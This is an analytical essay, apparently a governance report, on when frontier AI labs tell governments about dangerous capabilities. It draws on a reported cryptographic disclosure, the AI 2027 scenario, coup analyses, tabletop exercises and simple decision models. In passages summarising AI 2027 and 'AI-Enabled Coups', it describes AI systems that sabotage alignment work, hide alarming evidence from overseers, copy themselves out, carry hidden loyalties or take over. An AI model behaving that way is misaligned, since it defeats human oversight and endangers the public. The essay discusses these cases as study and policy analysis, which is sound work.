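Outsiders tried to work out the rest. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, collected their guesses, none of which is confirmed, on 4 December in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had been among those briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods of protecting web traffic today, were affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred a possible attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had heard from a source he considered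 reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken".

Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when an attack needs clearly less work than its designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out. The best published attack on a good 256-bit elliptic curve takes about $2^{128}$ steps. An attack that took $2^{100}$ steps would be about 270 million times faster and a major result, but a computer doing $10^{18}$ steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. The labs' discovery could be similarly impractical or much closer to practical use. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the labs nor the government have explained whether the weaknesses merely undermine some mathematical assumptions or defeat the algorithms completely.

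Keeping the algorithms secret gives people only limited protection. If Valsorda guessed correctly, the government's advice to defenders also revealed to attackers where to look.

### Why the missing dates matter

The labs wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly". To check this, an outsider would need to know when each lab's researchers understood what they had found and when someone told an official.

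A gap of a few days would be very good, but a gap of ten weeks would mean that only the company's own security protected one of the world's most valuable secrets during that time. "In recent months" is compatible with either. Outsiders could work out that the delay with Mythos Preview was about a month at most, but they cannot set any such limit here.

The dates would also help establish how many labs came forward voluntarily. If each lab went to the government without knowing about the other's discovery, the leaders of both independently chose to do so. But if one lab reported first and officials then asked its competitor whether it had found anything similar, the competitor's disclosure would be much weaker evidence of what a lab does when nobody asks.

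Publishing the dates might help a foreign lab estimate how capable a model has to be to find the same weaknesses, and so how soon its own models could do it. That is a legitimate reason not to publish them, but the labs could still show them in confidence to members of Congress or to the outside evaluators they now host. Officials know when the reports reached them, but they probably depend on the labs' word for the dates of discovery, unless they have seen the labs' internal records.

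### Notice, and a say over publication

The labs clearly gave notice, one of the four degrees of government involvement. They also gave officials a say, but only over publication. They describe "close consultation on what to disclose and when", which doesn't cover what the labs train, release or study. Nothing in the joint statement suggests that officials used the models. Officials may have done so under the August framework or a testing agreement, but neither the labs nor the agencies have announced it. The labs kept control of the models.

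Consultation is not a veto, and it is unclear who would have prevailed if the labs and officials had disagreed. The labs added that they had been "emphasizing the need to move responsibly and quickly", which may be a polite way of saying they wanted to go faster than officials did. The agencies announced the discoveries three days before the labs gave their own account. When journalists asked Whitehouse who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said these were questions "for NSA". From London, at least, the NSA appeared to control the information.

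The labs gave the government influence over an announcement but were less accommodating about their research. They argued that slowing legitimate work on cryptography would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in support. Johnson reads this as pushback against proposals to restrict such research by American AI companies. The labs promised more safeguards to prevent their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they would design these safeguards themselves.

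The disclosure was also somewhat less voluntary than it looks. The NSA runs the classified hacking tests under the early-access order, so a lab that hoped to sell one of these models would have to expect that the agency might discover on its own what the model could do to cryptography. After the export controls in June, no lab would have wanted to explain why it hadn't reported this.

### Two messages from one government

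The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices of 2 December. One called the discoveries part of a significant threat and demanded immediate action, while the other was reassuring. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) describes "a strange tension" within the NSA's message itself.

Both notices can be true. The NSA wrote mainly for the owners of classified networks, whereas the joint notice was for everyone. Suppose an agency sends messages that must stay secret for 20 years, and needs five years to replace its cryptography. A message sent just before the replacement is finished must stay secret until 25 years from now. If an attack becomes practical in 15 years, an adversary who recorded the message will be able to read it ten years too early. The agency therefore needs to hurry now, even though no bank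 account is in danger today. The NSA mentioned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

A few sentences explaining this would have prevented much of the confusion. Instead, experts had to urge calm, as Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. By Saturday, an unnamed US official was telling Axios, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

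NIST, the agency responsible for civilian cryptographic standards, contributed little. It posted one short statement, at 5:33 p.m. on 3 December, which named no algorithms (NIST, 2026). Soghoian points out that the confidence NIST expressed seems to concern Anthropic's published paper, not the secret findings. NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the old standards. Soghoian found the NSA more useful on technical matters, even though many cryptographers distrust it. He worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade that breaks important systems.

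The government was only partly to blame for this. Anthropic published its unrelated paper two days before the warnings, and many people thought the two discoveries were the same. The government also couldn't be completely clear while keeping the algorithms secret.

Officials also got some difficult things right. They prepared technical guidance, briefed a close ally and had the support of eight large companies within a day. President Trump had already signed an order in June to speed up the transition to post-quantum cryptography. The week suggests that the government can act on a lab's technical warning but explains it badly to the public. The government was much better prepared than it had been for Mythos Preview, partly because cryptographers had spent years getting ready for quantum computers. Nobody has prepared a comparable programme for an AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage.

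The case also bears on the government's intentions. The NSA both protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes, so the labs' report may have given it a new tool for spying. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and had been exploiting them. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but his organisation learned of it from the Americans, who probably wouldn't have admitted to knowing for years. Soghoian adds that the government's procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the underlying mathematics.

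In this case the government did warn the public, which makes the weaknesses less useful for spying because foreign targets can also switch to new algorithms. That offers some reassurance to a lab that feared officials would keep its discovery secret. But switching will take years, and the NSA may be able to use the weaknesses in the meantime.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded to the labs' statement by calling cooperation between the companies and the federal government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". He wrote that the labs had to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". The accord does not require labs to report such discoveries, but Clayton chairs the administration's AI task force, and a signatory that withheld the next one would now find it harder to claim that nobody had expected it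 to tell the government.

### Would a lab report a decisive capability the same way?

The labs had very little to gain from silence. If one of them had sold the weaknesses to a foreign service or used them to rob banks, it would have committed serious crimes and probably destroyed a business worth over a trillion dollars. Keeping them secret without using them would have earned nothing and left the lab's own systems exposed.

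A decisive capability would be very different from the cryptographic weaknesses. A lab with an AI that speeds up research could use it every day, lawfully and at a great profit, without telling anyone. It would risk ruin only if it used the AI for something like an attack or a seizure of power. Even then, the threat of punishment deters the lab only while the state is stronger, and a truly decisive capability might change that.

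Two labs also made the discovery at about the same time, which suggests that others could soon follow. A lab that had wanted to keep the weaknesses secret could not have expected to do so for long. If there were a 10% chance each month that somebody else would find and report them, the secret would have only a 28% chance of lasting a year, since $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$. Once another lab reported the weaknesses, the silent lab would have to explain why it had not.

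This pressure would be weaker on a lab deciding whether to report a model. Anyone who studies the same mathematics can find the same weakness, but a rival that reports its own model reveals nothing directly about another lab's. Some pressure would remain, because the rival's report might prompt officials to question every lab, and American labs are usually only a few months apart. The pressure would be weakest if one lab had pulled far ahead.

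Probably the most important difference is that neither lab had to give up its model. Researchers can describe a weakness to officials, who can then tell everyone to change algorithms. The labs paid for a faster upgrade and some extra safeguards, and they kept what makes them valuable. With a decisive capability, the model itself would be the source of the danger. A lab could still report the model to officials, but the rest of the world would have no algorithm to replace. The lab would know before contacting the government that officials' main options would be to restrict the model, use it or take it over.

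Officials might still learn of a lab's progress indirectly. A model capable of decisive research would probably make other discoveries, some of them dangerous to outsiders, and a lab would have good reason to report those. The agencies could tell from the cryptographic findings that the labs' unreleased models were very strong at mathematics. But a lab can report a discovery without revealing how much the model has accelerated the lab's research. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement described the models that found the weaknesses only as "unreleased".

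## AI 2027 and other accounts of a lab's last months before decisive capability

Nobody outside a lab has seen its leaders decide what to do with a decisive capability. The closest substitutes for observing that decision are the detailed scenario in AI 2027, several essays about what lab leaders would have reason to do, and games in which people role-play executives and officials.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and builds a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. Co-author Eli Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team tried to write what they thought most likely on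 the main points, including government involvement. He said they then had to fill in many details that they knew were individually improbable.

### A briefing in February, a vote in October

In AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain has Agent-1 by late 2025, a model that is good at AI research and hacking and could help terrorists design biological weapons. The company assures the government that the model will refuse malicious requests. A year later, the Defense Department begins buying OpenBrain's services for cyber operations, data analysis and research.

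By January 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-2 has tripled the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. The safety team finds that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. OpenBrain decides not to release it, and the only people who know everything it can do are about 200 employees, 50 government officials, and the Chinese spies who have worked inside the company for years.

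In AI 2027, OpenBrain presents its model Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI testers in February. The company's leaders think the executive branch is the only body that could still stop them, and that officials would be displeased to find out some other way. They also hope for help with security, less red tape, a federal law overriding state rules and perhaps action against their competitors. The officials are most interested in the model's hacking skills. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, but the President's advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it, and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract.

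China steals Agent-2's weights before those requirements take effect. OpenBrain tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team. The theft therefore puts government personnel inside the lab, which the briefing had not done. But they are there to prevent another theft, and nobody has asked them to judge whether the model is safe.

In AI 2027, fewer people outside the project learn about the later models. The President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3 by May, but America's allies have not. OpenBrain had agreed to show Britain's AI Security Institute its models before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the agreement did not cover models used only internally. Everyone working on the models now needs a security clearance, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs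 because they might become whistleblowers.

The White House grasps what is happening only in August, when AI is clearly doing most of the research. OpenBrain assures the President that its systems are fully obedient. In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work on its own alignment and describe them in a memo. The company's leaders consider the evidence circumstantial, and nothing in AI 2027 suggests that they send the memo to the White House.

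A whistleblower gives the memo to *The New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and the administration, already nervous, sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The administration considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

In the scenario, officials are notified eight months before they get a formal say. OpenBrain volunteers the information that makes its model attractive to them, while the strongest evidence of danger comes out through a leak. A real lab could do the same without lying, by briefing officials accurately on what a model can do and leaving out the test results most likely to make them stop it.

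Eight months is also a long time at the pace described in AI 2027. In February, a month of work at OpenBrain produces three months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress. In September, with Agent-4, a month of work produces 50 times the ordinary amount, or more than four years' worth. A lab that delayed a briefing by a month would therefore be hiding far more progress in September than in February.

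The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, whose successor keeps alarming evidence from the committee, and AI eventually takes over. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five nearest American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders go along because they get places in the merged project. AI 2027 calls this "soft nationalization" and predicts that it would be a legal and political nightmare if the leaders resisted.

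### What has changed since the authors wrote it

In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimate that real AI progress is running at roughly 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They count one prediction for mid-2026 as more wrong than right, because China does not seem to have merged its AI projects. They also think real labs have weaker security than OpenBrain did at that stage, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is yet secure against its own AI agents.

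Their expected dates have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and around 2030 by early 2026. In April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A lab has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

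These revisions are mostly about technology, and the team's forecasts now assume that no government slows anything down. They are therefore little help in judging how well AI 2027 predicted the behaviour of officials, who have acted earlier than in the story. The Pentagon signed contracts with four labs in July 2025, more than a year before its fictional deal with OpenBrain. Officials influenced who could use GPT-5.6 in June 2026, sixteen months before OpenBrain gets its committee. Britain's institute, which sees nothing in the story, was able to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

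AI 2027 probably underestimated how strongly officials would react to hacking. But the real interventions so far have concerned who may use a model that the lab wanted to share or sell. No official is known to have restricted a lab's use of its own model for research, the issue on which the fictional committee votes.

AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives governments a larger role. It recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the American government in the scenario acts once it realises that it cannot control events while the race continues.

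### Telling the President but not the public

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 essay for AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo explained why he expects secrecy. He thought labs typically announced a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen this gap while their AI built better AI, because they would fear a public backlash, stiffer competition and an order to stop or slow down. He also expected that fewer people would need to know as AI took over the research.

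He still expects the White House to know the secret, and his reasoning doesn't assume that the lab's leaders have good intentions. If they don't tell the President and an employee blows the whistle, the President may be alarmed and shut the project down. If they have already told him that the technology is dangerous and must be kept from China, he will first see the whistleblower as a traitor. He can also help to prevent or discredit leaks. The President lacks the expertise to judge the lab's safety case, and he will hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them might leak.

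On this argument, a lab might notify a few officials to avoid scrutiny from everybody else. The Manhattan Project's leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, while Soviet spies kept Stalin informed. An AGI project run the same way would have official approval, but perhaps a few dozen people would decide whether its AI was safe, so a call to the White House would not prove that a lab had submitted to public control.

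Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race worse. He now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out through espionage. He wants chief executives to publicly promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a model passed certain benchmarks, the lab would publish its best internal results, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, and publish its case that those models are safe. Employees could criticise that case in public without asking permission.

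One reader objected in the comments that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If so, domestic rivals and developers of freely downloadable models might learn something from disclosure. The objection is good against publishing methods but weaker against publishing test scores and safety arguments, which give competitors less to copy. A rival can still learn from a score that an approach is worth trying.

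Another objection is that competition would make a long secret impossible. A commenter on the forum post *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* argues that a hidden surge of this kind would need a sudden jump in capability, because if progress were steadier, investors would see the value coming and fund many competitors. The labs are currently close in capability, which supports this argument. But a close race only limits how long one lab can be the only one with a capability. It does not force any lab to reveal it, and three labs could reach the same point within weeks and all keep it secret.

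The labs were more open in 2026 than one might expect from Kokotajlo's argument. Anthropic published figures on how much Claude sped up its research, and leaders of three labs called for limits on such work. But the labs still had close rivals then, and a commercial reason to advertise their progress. Kokotajlo is predicting what they would do later, when an announcement could make them lose the project.

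### What lab leaders could do with a hidden model

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines the worst use of such a secret. In the past, anyone trying to seize power needed soldiers, officials and other people to cooperate, and enough refusals could defeat the attempt. Advanced AI could do those people's work, so a small group that controlled it would need far fewer human allies.

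"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone inside a lab could train a hidden loyalty into its models. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, strategic planning and weapons design.

A lab's leaders would be best placed to use the second and third. They could start with a model that automates the lab's research and keep its successors to themselves, so that after some months their private AI was far better than anything the government had. If they gave the first model a hidden loyalty, it could pass this on to each new model it helped to build. The lab would eventually sell these models to government agencies and the armed forces, which would have no obvious reason to suspect them. The leaders would then have told the government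 about the models, and even handed them over, while keeping control of them.

AI 2027 makes a similar point in the ending where OpenBrain slows down. Some of the executives and officials who now share control fantasise about taking over the world. AI 2027 suggests that an executive could justify this to himself as self-defence, thinking that the President will soon demand AIs loyal to him personally, so someone must act first. The President could see his own seizure of power as a return to democracy, since nobody voted for the chief executive.

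Nobody in the story acts on the fantasy, some because they have scruples and others because they worry that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The models in this ending also reason in readable English, which makes it hard to keep a loyalty secret. The committee also requires all its members to approve changes to the rules the AI follows, and lets them all read the logs of one another's conversations with it.

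Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" proposes safeguards that would ideally be in place before a lab is close to decisive capability. Labs would forbid their models to help with coups, even when the lab itself is the user. Independent auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, and security would be strong enough to stop senior insiders from tampering with a model. Several independent parties would have access to the most powerful capabilities and to information about how the lab uses them. Governments would oversee the labs, set rules for their own use of AI, and buy military systems from more than one supplier.

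The coup argument makes secrecy look much more dangerous, but it does not support handing everything to the President. Doing so would reduce the risk of a coup by the lab's chief executive but could increase the risk of one by the President. A lab worried about both would want to inform the White House, Congress and outside auditors at about the same time. This would be slower and more likely to leak than a private briefing, and the lab's leaders would lose most of the advantages that Kokotajlo expects them to seek from the President.

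### Why a lab might want the state involved

The strongest practical reason for a lab to call the government is the risk of theft. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can defend itself against criminals but not against China's intelligence services, and it gets substantial help only after China steals its Agent-2 model. A real lab that had learned from this story would ask for protection earlier. Stix and colleagues suggest that labs be open with the government about their internal models in exchange for better security and access to energy. This would give officials something to offer a lab that had no other reason to come forward.

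The state can also give a lab some legal protection. An official request to delay a release or share a model with competitors gives directors a better answer to angry shareholders, and government permission could reduce the antitrust risk of a joint pause. But neither would make the lab immune from lawsuits, and a future administration might withdraw that support.

A lab may care most about the government's power over rival labs. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors press for rules that would slow it down in the summer of 2027, but they fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support. By November, their computing power belongs to OpenBrain. If real executives expected the government to build its project around one company, each would want to approach the government first. That would bring the government in early, but the lab's aim would be to use the government to beat its rivals.

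*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, describes how a more conscientious lab might behave. His imaginary lab, Magma, develops AI as fast as it can until AI meaningfully speeds up the lab's own research. Until then, its safety staff mainly raise awareness of the risks, get ready to use AI for safety research, and arrange extreme security. After that, Magma aims to hand over safety research to AI systems it has good reason to trust, take part in a long coordinated pause, or give up its place at the frontier.

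Magma, the lab in Clymer's plan, would need the state for both the pause and the security. Officials would also have to learn of the danger early, because they are unlikely to agree in time if they first hear of it when they are asked to halt the race. But the plan gives Magma a reason to keep racing until quite late, on the theory that a leading developer has more influence than one that has dropped out, so officials would have to trust that Magma would stop when it said it would.

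Another argument for coming forward is that officials will take control anyway once they understand what is at stake, as Aschenbrenner predicted. If so, a lab that comes forward early can at least bargain over the terms. But the fictional President gets a full briefing in February and does almost nothing, because he depends on advisers who don't want him to intervene. A lab's leaders might therefore conclude that they could inform the government and still keep control for months, which would make the argument less persuasive.

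They might also calculate that silence is worth the risk. Suppose that keeping the model secret gains the lab $G$ if nobody finds out and costs it $L$ if somebody does, and that the chance of discovery is $p$. Silence pays only if $(1-p)G > pL$, which means

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If a lab would lose nine times as much from discovery as it would gain from secrecy, it should stay silent only when the chance of discovery is below 10%. Few labs could count on that, because employees, investors or foreign spies might reveal the secret. If the gain and the loss are equal, the lab can accept a risk of up to 50%. A decisive capability would raise the risk the lab can accept, because it would make the secret more valuable and might leave the government less able to punish the lab. OpenBrain's reasons for talking to the government in February 2027 would therefore be weaker by September, when it has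 Agent-4.

### What happened in the role-playing games

In games, people other than the scenario's writers make the choices. The longest-running series is Intelligence Rising, in which players act as states, such as the United States and China, or companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Gruetzemacher, Avin and their co-authors (2025) drew on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. They report that races between players were destabilising, that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, and that company and national interests were hard to align. The last finding counts against assuming that companies will hand over their work when the state wants it. But it is based on facilitators' impressions across many games, which are much weaker evidence than a count of how often company players kept a secret.

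The AI Futures Project has run its own game more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. Each game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. The project reports that sometimes "the governments are asleep at the wheel", and the leading company ends up with the power. A listing for a more recent version, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, lists separate roles for the company's leadership and its safety team, so players can act out a disagreement about whom to tell.

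These games start too late to show whether a lab would approach the government on its own initiative. The original version begins in April 2027, when the company has built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen its weights. In AI 2027, OpenBrain briefed the government two months before that, so the government already knows something when play begins, though the players can decide how much more to reveal.

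Other exercises leave out the company's decision about whether to bring in the government. RAND, the American research organisation, runs a series called Day After AGI, in which players act as senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to a crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran three similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. Such exercises can help governments prepare for being contacted by a lab, but they begin when officials already know about the problem.

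Even a game that started at the right moment would be weak evidence of what real executives would do. Players who hand over a fictional company don't risk the fortune that a lab's founders could lose. They also have only an afternoon and no staff who might resign. They know from the invitation that the game is about AGI, whereas a real executive may spend weeks unsure whether the model is decisive. People who volunteer for such games are probably also more worried about AI than most officials and investors.

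The scenario and the games also support each other less than they seem to. Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on more than a dozen games to write *AI 2027*, and the later games start from a situation in *AI 2027*. If *AI 2027* is wrong about how a lab would treat the government, players who began from its story could easily repeat the mistake.

Lifland described another weakness of a single storyline on the AXRP podcast. If some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event in two years is about 52% ($1 - 0.97^{24} \approx 0.52$). Lifland thinks his team probably included too few surprises. A rival's accident, a sudden change of president or a chief executive's dismissal could each decide whether a lab brought in the government, though none of them would look likely in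 any particular month.

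## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists seven real cases alongside the story of AI 2027. The third column uses the four degrees of government involvement: notice, access, a say and control.

| Case | What the lab had or planned | What it offered the government | What it kept | What it stood to gain | How the government was treating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's sale to Google, 2014 | Plans for AGI | Nothing; an ethics board would control any AGI | A ban on military uses, for some years | Independence from Google | Not involved |
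| OpenAI's early plans, 2015–18 | Plans for AGI and little money | Notice of China's supposed progress; a "government project" only in a private email | All decisions about its research | Billions in public money | Sceptical of its claims |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025–26 | Claude, a finished model | Access, for most military uses | Bans on two uses; decisions about training | A contract worth up to $200 million, and influence | As a valued supplier, then as a security risk |
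| Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | A very strong hacking tool | Notice and access, later a limited say over who could use it | The model and its research | Help with repairs; relief from the blacklisting | Blacklisted by the Pentagon, courted by other agencies |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A model ready for release | Notice, and a say over the first users | Decisions about what to build | A release without a fight | Had just put export controls on a rival |
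| Calls for limits, November 2026 | AI that speeds up AI research | A say, if a law binds every lab | Its own decisions until then | Limits on rivals | Friendly, but opposed to strict rules |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | Flaws in widely used cryptography | Notice, and a say over publication | The models that found them | Faster repairs, including to its own systems | Cooperative |
| AI 2027 (fiction) | AI that automates AI research | Notice, eight months before officials got a formal say | Control, and the most worrying test results | Security, fewer rules, action against rivals | Supportive until a leak |

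### Notice came when a lab needed something

Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview when only other organisations could repair most of the flaws the model had found. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the cryptographic weaknesses, which nobody can remove without changing software across the internet. In both cases, the labs warned of a danger they needed others to fix.

More generally, labs have given notice when they needed something from the state, whether repairs, money or permission. OpenAI went to intelligence officials in 2017 because it wanted money. In June 2026 it showed the government GPT-5.6, presumably because it wanted to release the model without trouble.

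A security problem that a lab thought it could handle alone is a useful test of whether it would involve the government voluntarily. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. Executives told the staff that April but did not inform the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which reprints a New York Times report. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and the executives did not think national security was at stake, since they took the hacker for a private person who was not working for another state.

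OpenAI thought it needed nothing from the state and did not tell it about the breach, as the rule predicts. But the executives relied on their own judgement of who the hacker was, and the FBI never got the chance to check it. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets.

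### No lab offered control

None of the labs in the real cases offered the government control of a model. OpenAI came closest. Brockman mentioned a "government project" in a private 2017 email, and in 2023 the company suggested a joint project set up by governments, though no such project existed.

Seven cases are too few to establish much. Even if one lab in five would offer control in circumstances like these, the chance of seeing no offer in seven cases would be about 21%, since $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$. The cases are also not independent, because OpenAI or Anthropic took part in six of them.

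A bigger problem is that the published accounts don't describe any official asking to direct a lab's research. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, and the Commerce Department wanted to limit who could use two of Anthropic's models. A demand to direct research would be much harder for a lab to accept than either of these.

Under soft nationalization, such a demand would come only after several smaller ones. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts an outright takeover only if the smaller measures fail or a crisis occurs.

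### A simple model of the choice

A little arithmetic helps explain why labs have given notice but not control. The model below is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that a lab has a dangerous AI system the government doesn't know about, and its leaders are deciding whether to tell. Their choice depends on five quantities:

- $p$, the chance that the government finds out anyway
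- $L$, the extra loss to the lab if it does
- $h$, the value of the help the lab gains by telling
- $q$, the chance that telling leads to a takeover
- $K$, the loss to the leaders if they lose control

If they stay silent, they can expect to lose $pL$. If they tell, they gain $h$ but can expect to lose $qK$. Measured against silence, telling is therefore worth

$$pL + h - qK.$$

Suppose a lab keeps secrets badly and its government seldom takes companies over, with $p=0.6$, $L=50$, $h=10$, $q=0.3$ and $K=80$. Telling the government is worth $30+10-24=16$, so the lab tells. Now suppose the lab keeps secrets well and the government is more likely to take companies over, so that $p=0.2$ and $q=0.5$, with the other numbers unchanged. Telling is then worth $10+10-40=-20$, so the lab stays silent.

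Handing over control makes the loss of $K$ certain, but may bring more help, $h'$. Measured against silence, it is worth

$$pL + h' - K.$$

For the leaky lab, this beats telling only if $h'$ exceeds 66. The government would have to offer the 10 that the lab gets just by telling, plus 56 to make up for raising the chance of losing 80 from 30% to 100%. That might take something as large as closing down the lab's rivals, as the President does for OpenBrain in AI 2027.

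The risk of exposure, $pL$, is in both formulas, so it cancels out when the leaders compare telling the government with handing over control. Employees who might leak can push a lab into telling the government, but they give it no extra reason to hand over control once it has decided to tell.

The cryptographic weaknesses were easy to report because officials could act on them without taking over the models. With $q$, the chance of a takeover, close to zero, telling the government was worth about $pL + h$, which is positive as long as the government is some help. A decisive capability would make $K$, the lab's loss from a takeover, much larger. If $K$ exceeded about 133, even the leaky lab would stay silent, because a 30% chance of losing $K$ would outweigh the 40 it gains by telling.

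*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) analyzes a similar choice. People who have done something harmful can report themselves and pay a fixed penalty $r$, or say nothing and pay a penalty $s$ with probability $p$. They report if $r$ is no more than $ps$. For a lab, the expected loss is $qK-h$ from telling the government and $pL$ from staying silent.

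Kaplow and Shavell showed that an authority can set the penalty for people who report their own violations at, or just below, the expected penalty for staying silent. People then report themselves, deterrence barely changes, and the authority saves the cost of finding them.

A government could apply the same idea to the secretive lab by raising the chance of discovery from 20% to above 60%, or by lowering the chance of a takeover from 50% to below 25%. Promising not to take over the lab would probably take fewer resources than that much surveillance. But the authority in the 1991 model fixes its penalties in advance and keeps to them, whereas a lab cannot be sure that one official's promise will bind the next administration.

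The government could also punish concealment more harshly. The tight-lipped lab would tell the government once $L$ passed 150, three times its original value. But a lab that has already kept quiet for a month has to admit the delay when it tells, so a severe penalty might discourage late reports.

Research on what companies tell investors is a similar reason for caution. In an older model, higher damages could reduce voluntary disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) finds that this does not generally hold when managers receive news at random times between compulsory reports, and that stronger penalties can then increase disclosure, though only in certain ranges.

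### Leaks, rivals, thieves and a hostile administration

Suppose that each person who knows about the model has a 1% chance of revealing it to officials, independently of the others. If 22 people know, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 20%. If 92 know, it is about 60%, and the tight-lipped lab does equally well by telling officials or staying silent. Leaders can therefore make silence safer by informing fewer staff, which becomes easier as AI takes over the research.

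For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing these systems would help competitors. In three interviews, researchers doubted that a lab could keep its advantage, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and others make the same discoveries.

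Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to be interviewed, so they may not be typical. Field and colleagues note that the interviewees generally used "internal" to mean hidden from the public, not necessarily from the government.

A close rival raises $p$, because it might make the same discovery and report it. It also lowers $K$, because a model is worth less to its owner if a competitor will soon have one as good. If $K$ fell from 80 to 40, the tight-lipped lab would break even by telling. OpenAI and Anthropic competed in this way over the cryptographic weaknesses, and they pointed out in a joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

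But delay also hurts a lab more when a rival is close. If telling the government led to a review, and the lost time reduced the benefit to the lab by 15, $h$ would fall from 10 to −5, and telling would be worth −15 even with the lower $K$. A lab in a close race might therefore tell the government only if its rivals had to do the same.

Fear of foreign theft raises $h$. If protection from a foreign intelligence service were worth an extra 25 to the tight-lipped lab, telling the government would be worth 5 instead of −20. The RAND study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites suggests this protection could be very valuable. But the fear matters only if the lab's leaders believe a state is trying to steal from them. OpenAI suffered a theft in 2023 and did not ask for help, because it thought the thief was acting alone.

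A hostile administration raises $q$. At $q=0.5$, telling the government is worth nothing to the leaky lab. But such an administration would probably also punish concealment more severely. If $L$ rose from 50 to 80 at the same time, telling would be worth 18, slightly more than with the original $q$ and $L$. So a lab may still tell a hostile government, as Anthropic did when it briefed officials on Mythos Preview.

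The Cairo Review lists events that could push Washington towards a takeover. One is a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, especially if the lab admits that a general release would be unsafe. Another is a jump in capability that officials learn about too late. An alarming model could therefore lead to a takeover whether the lab reports it or hides it, which raises both $q$ and $L$.

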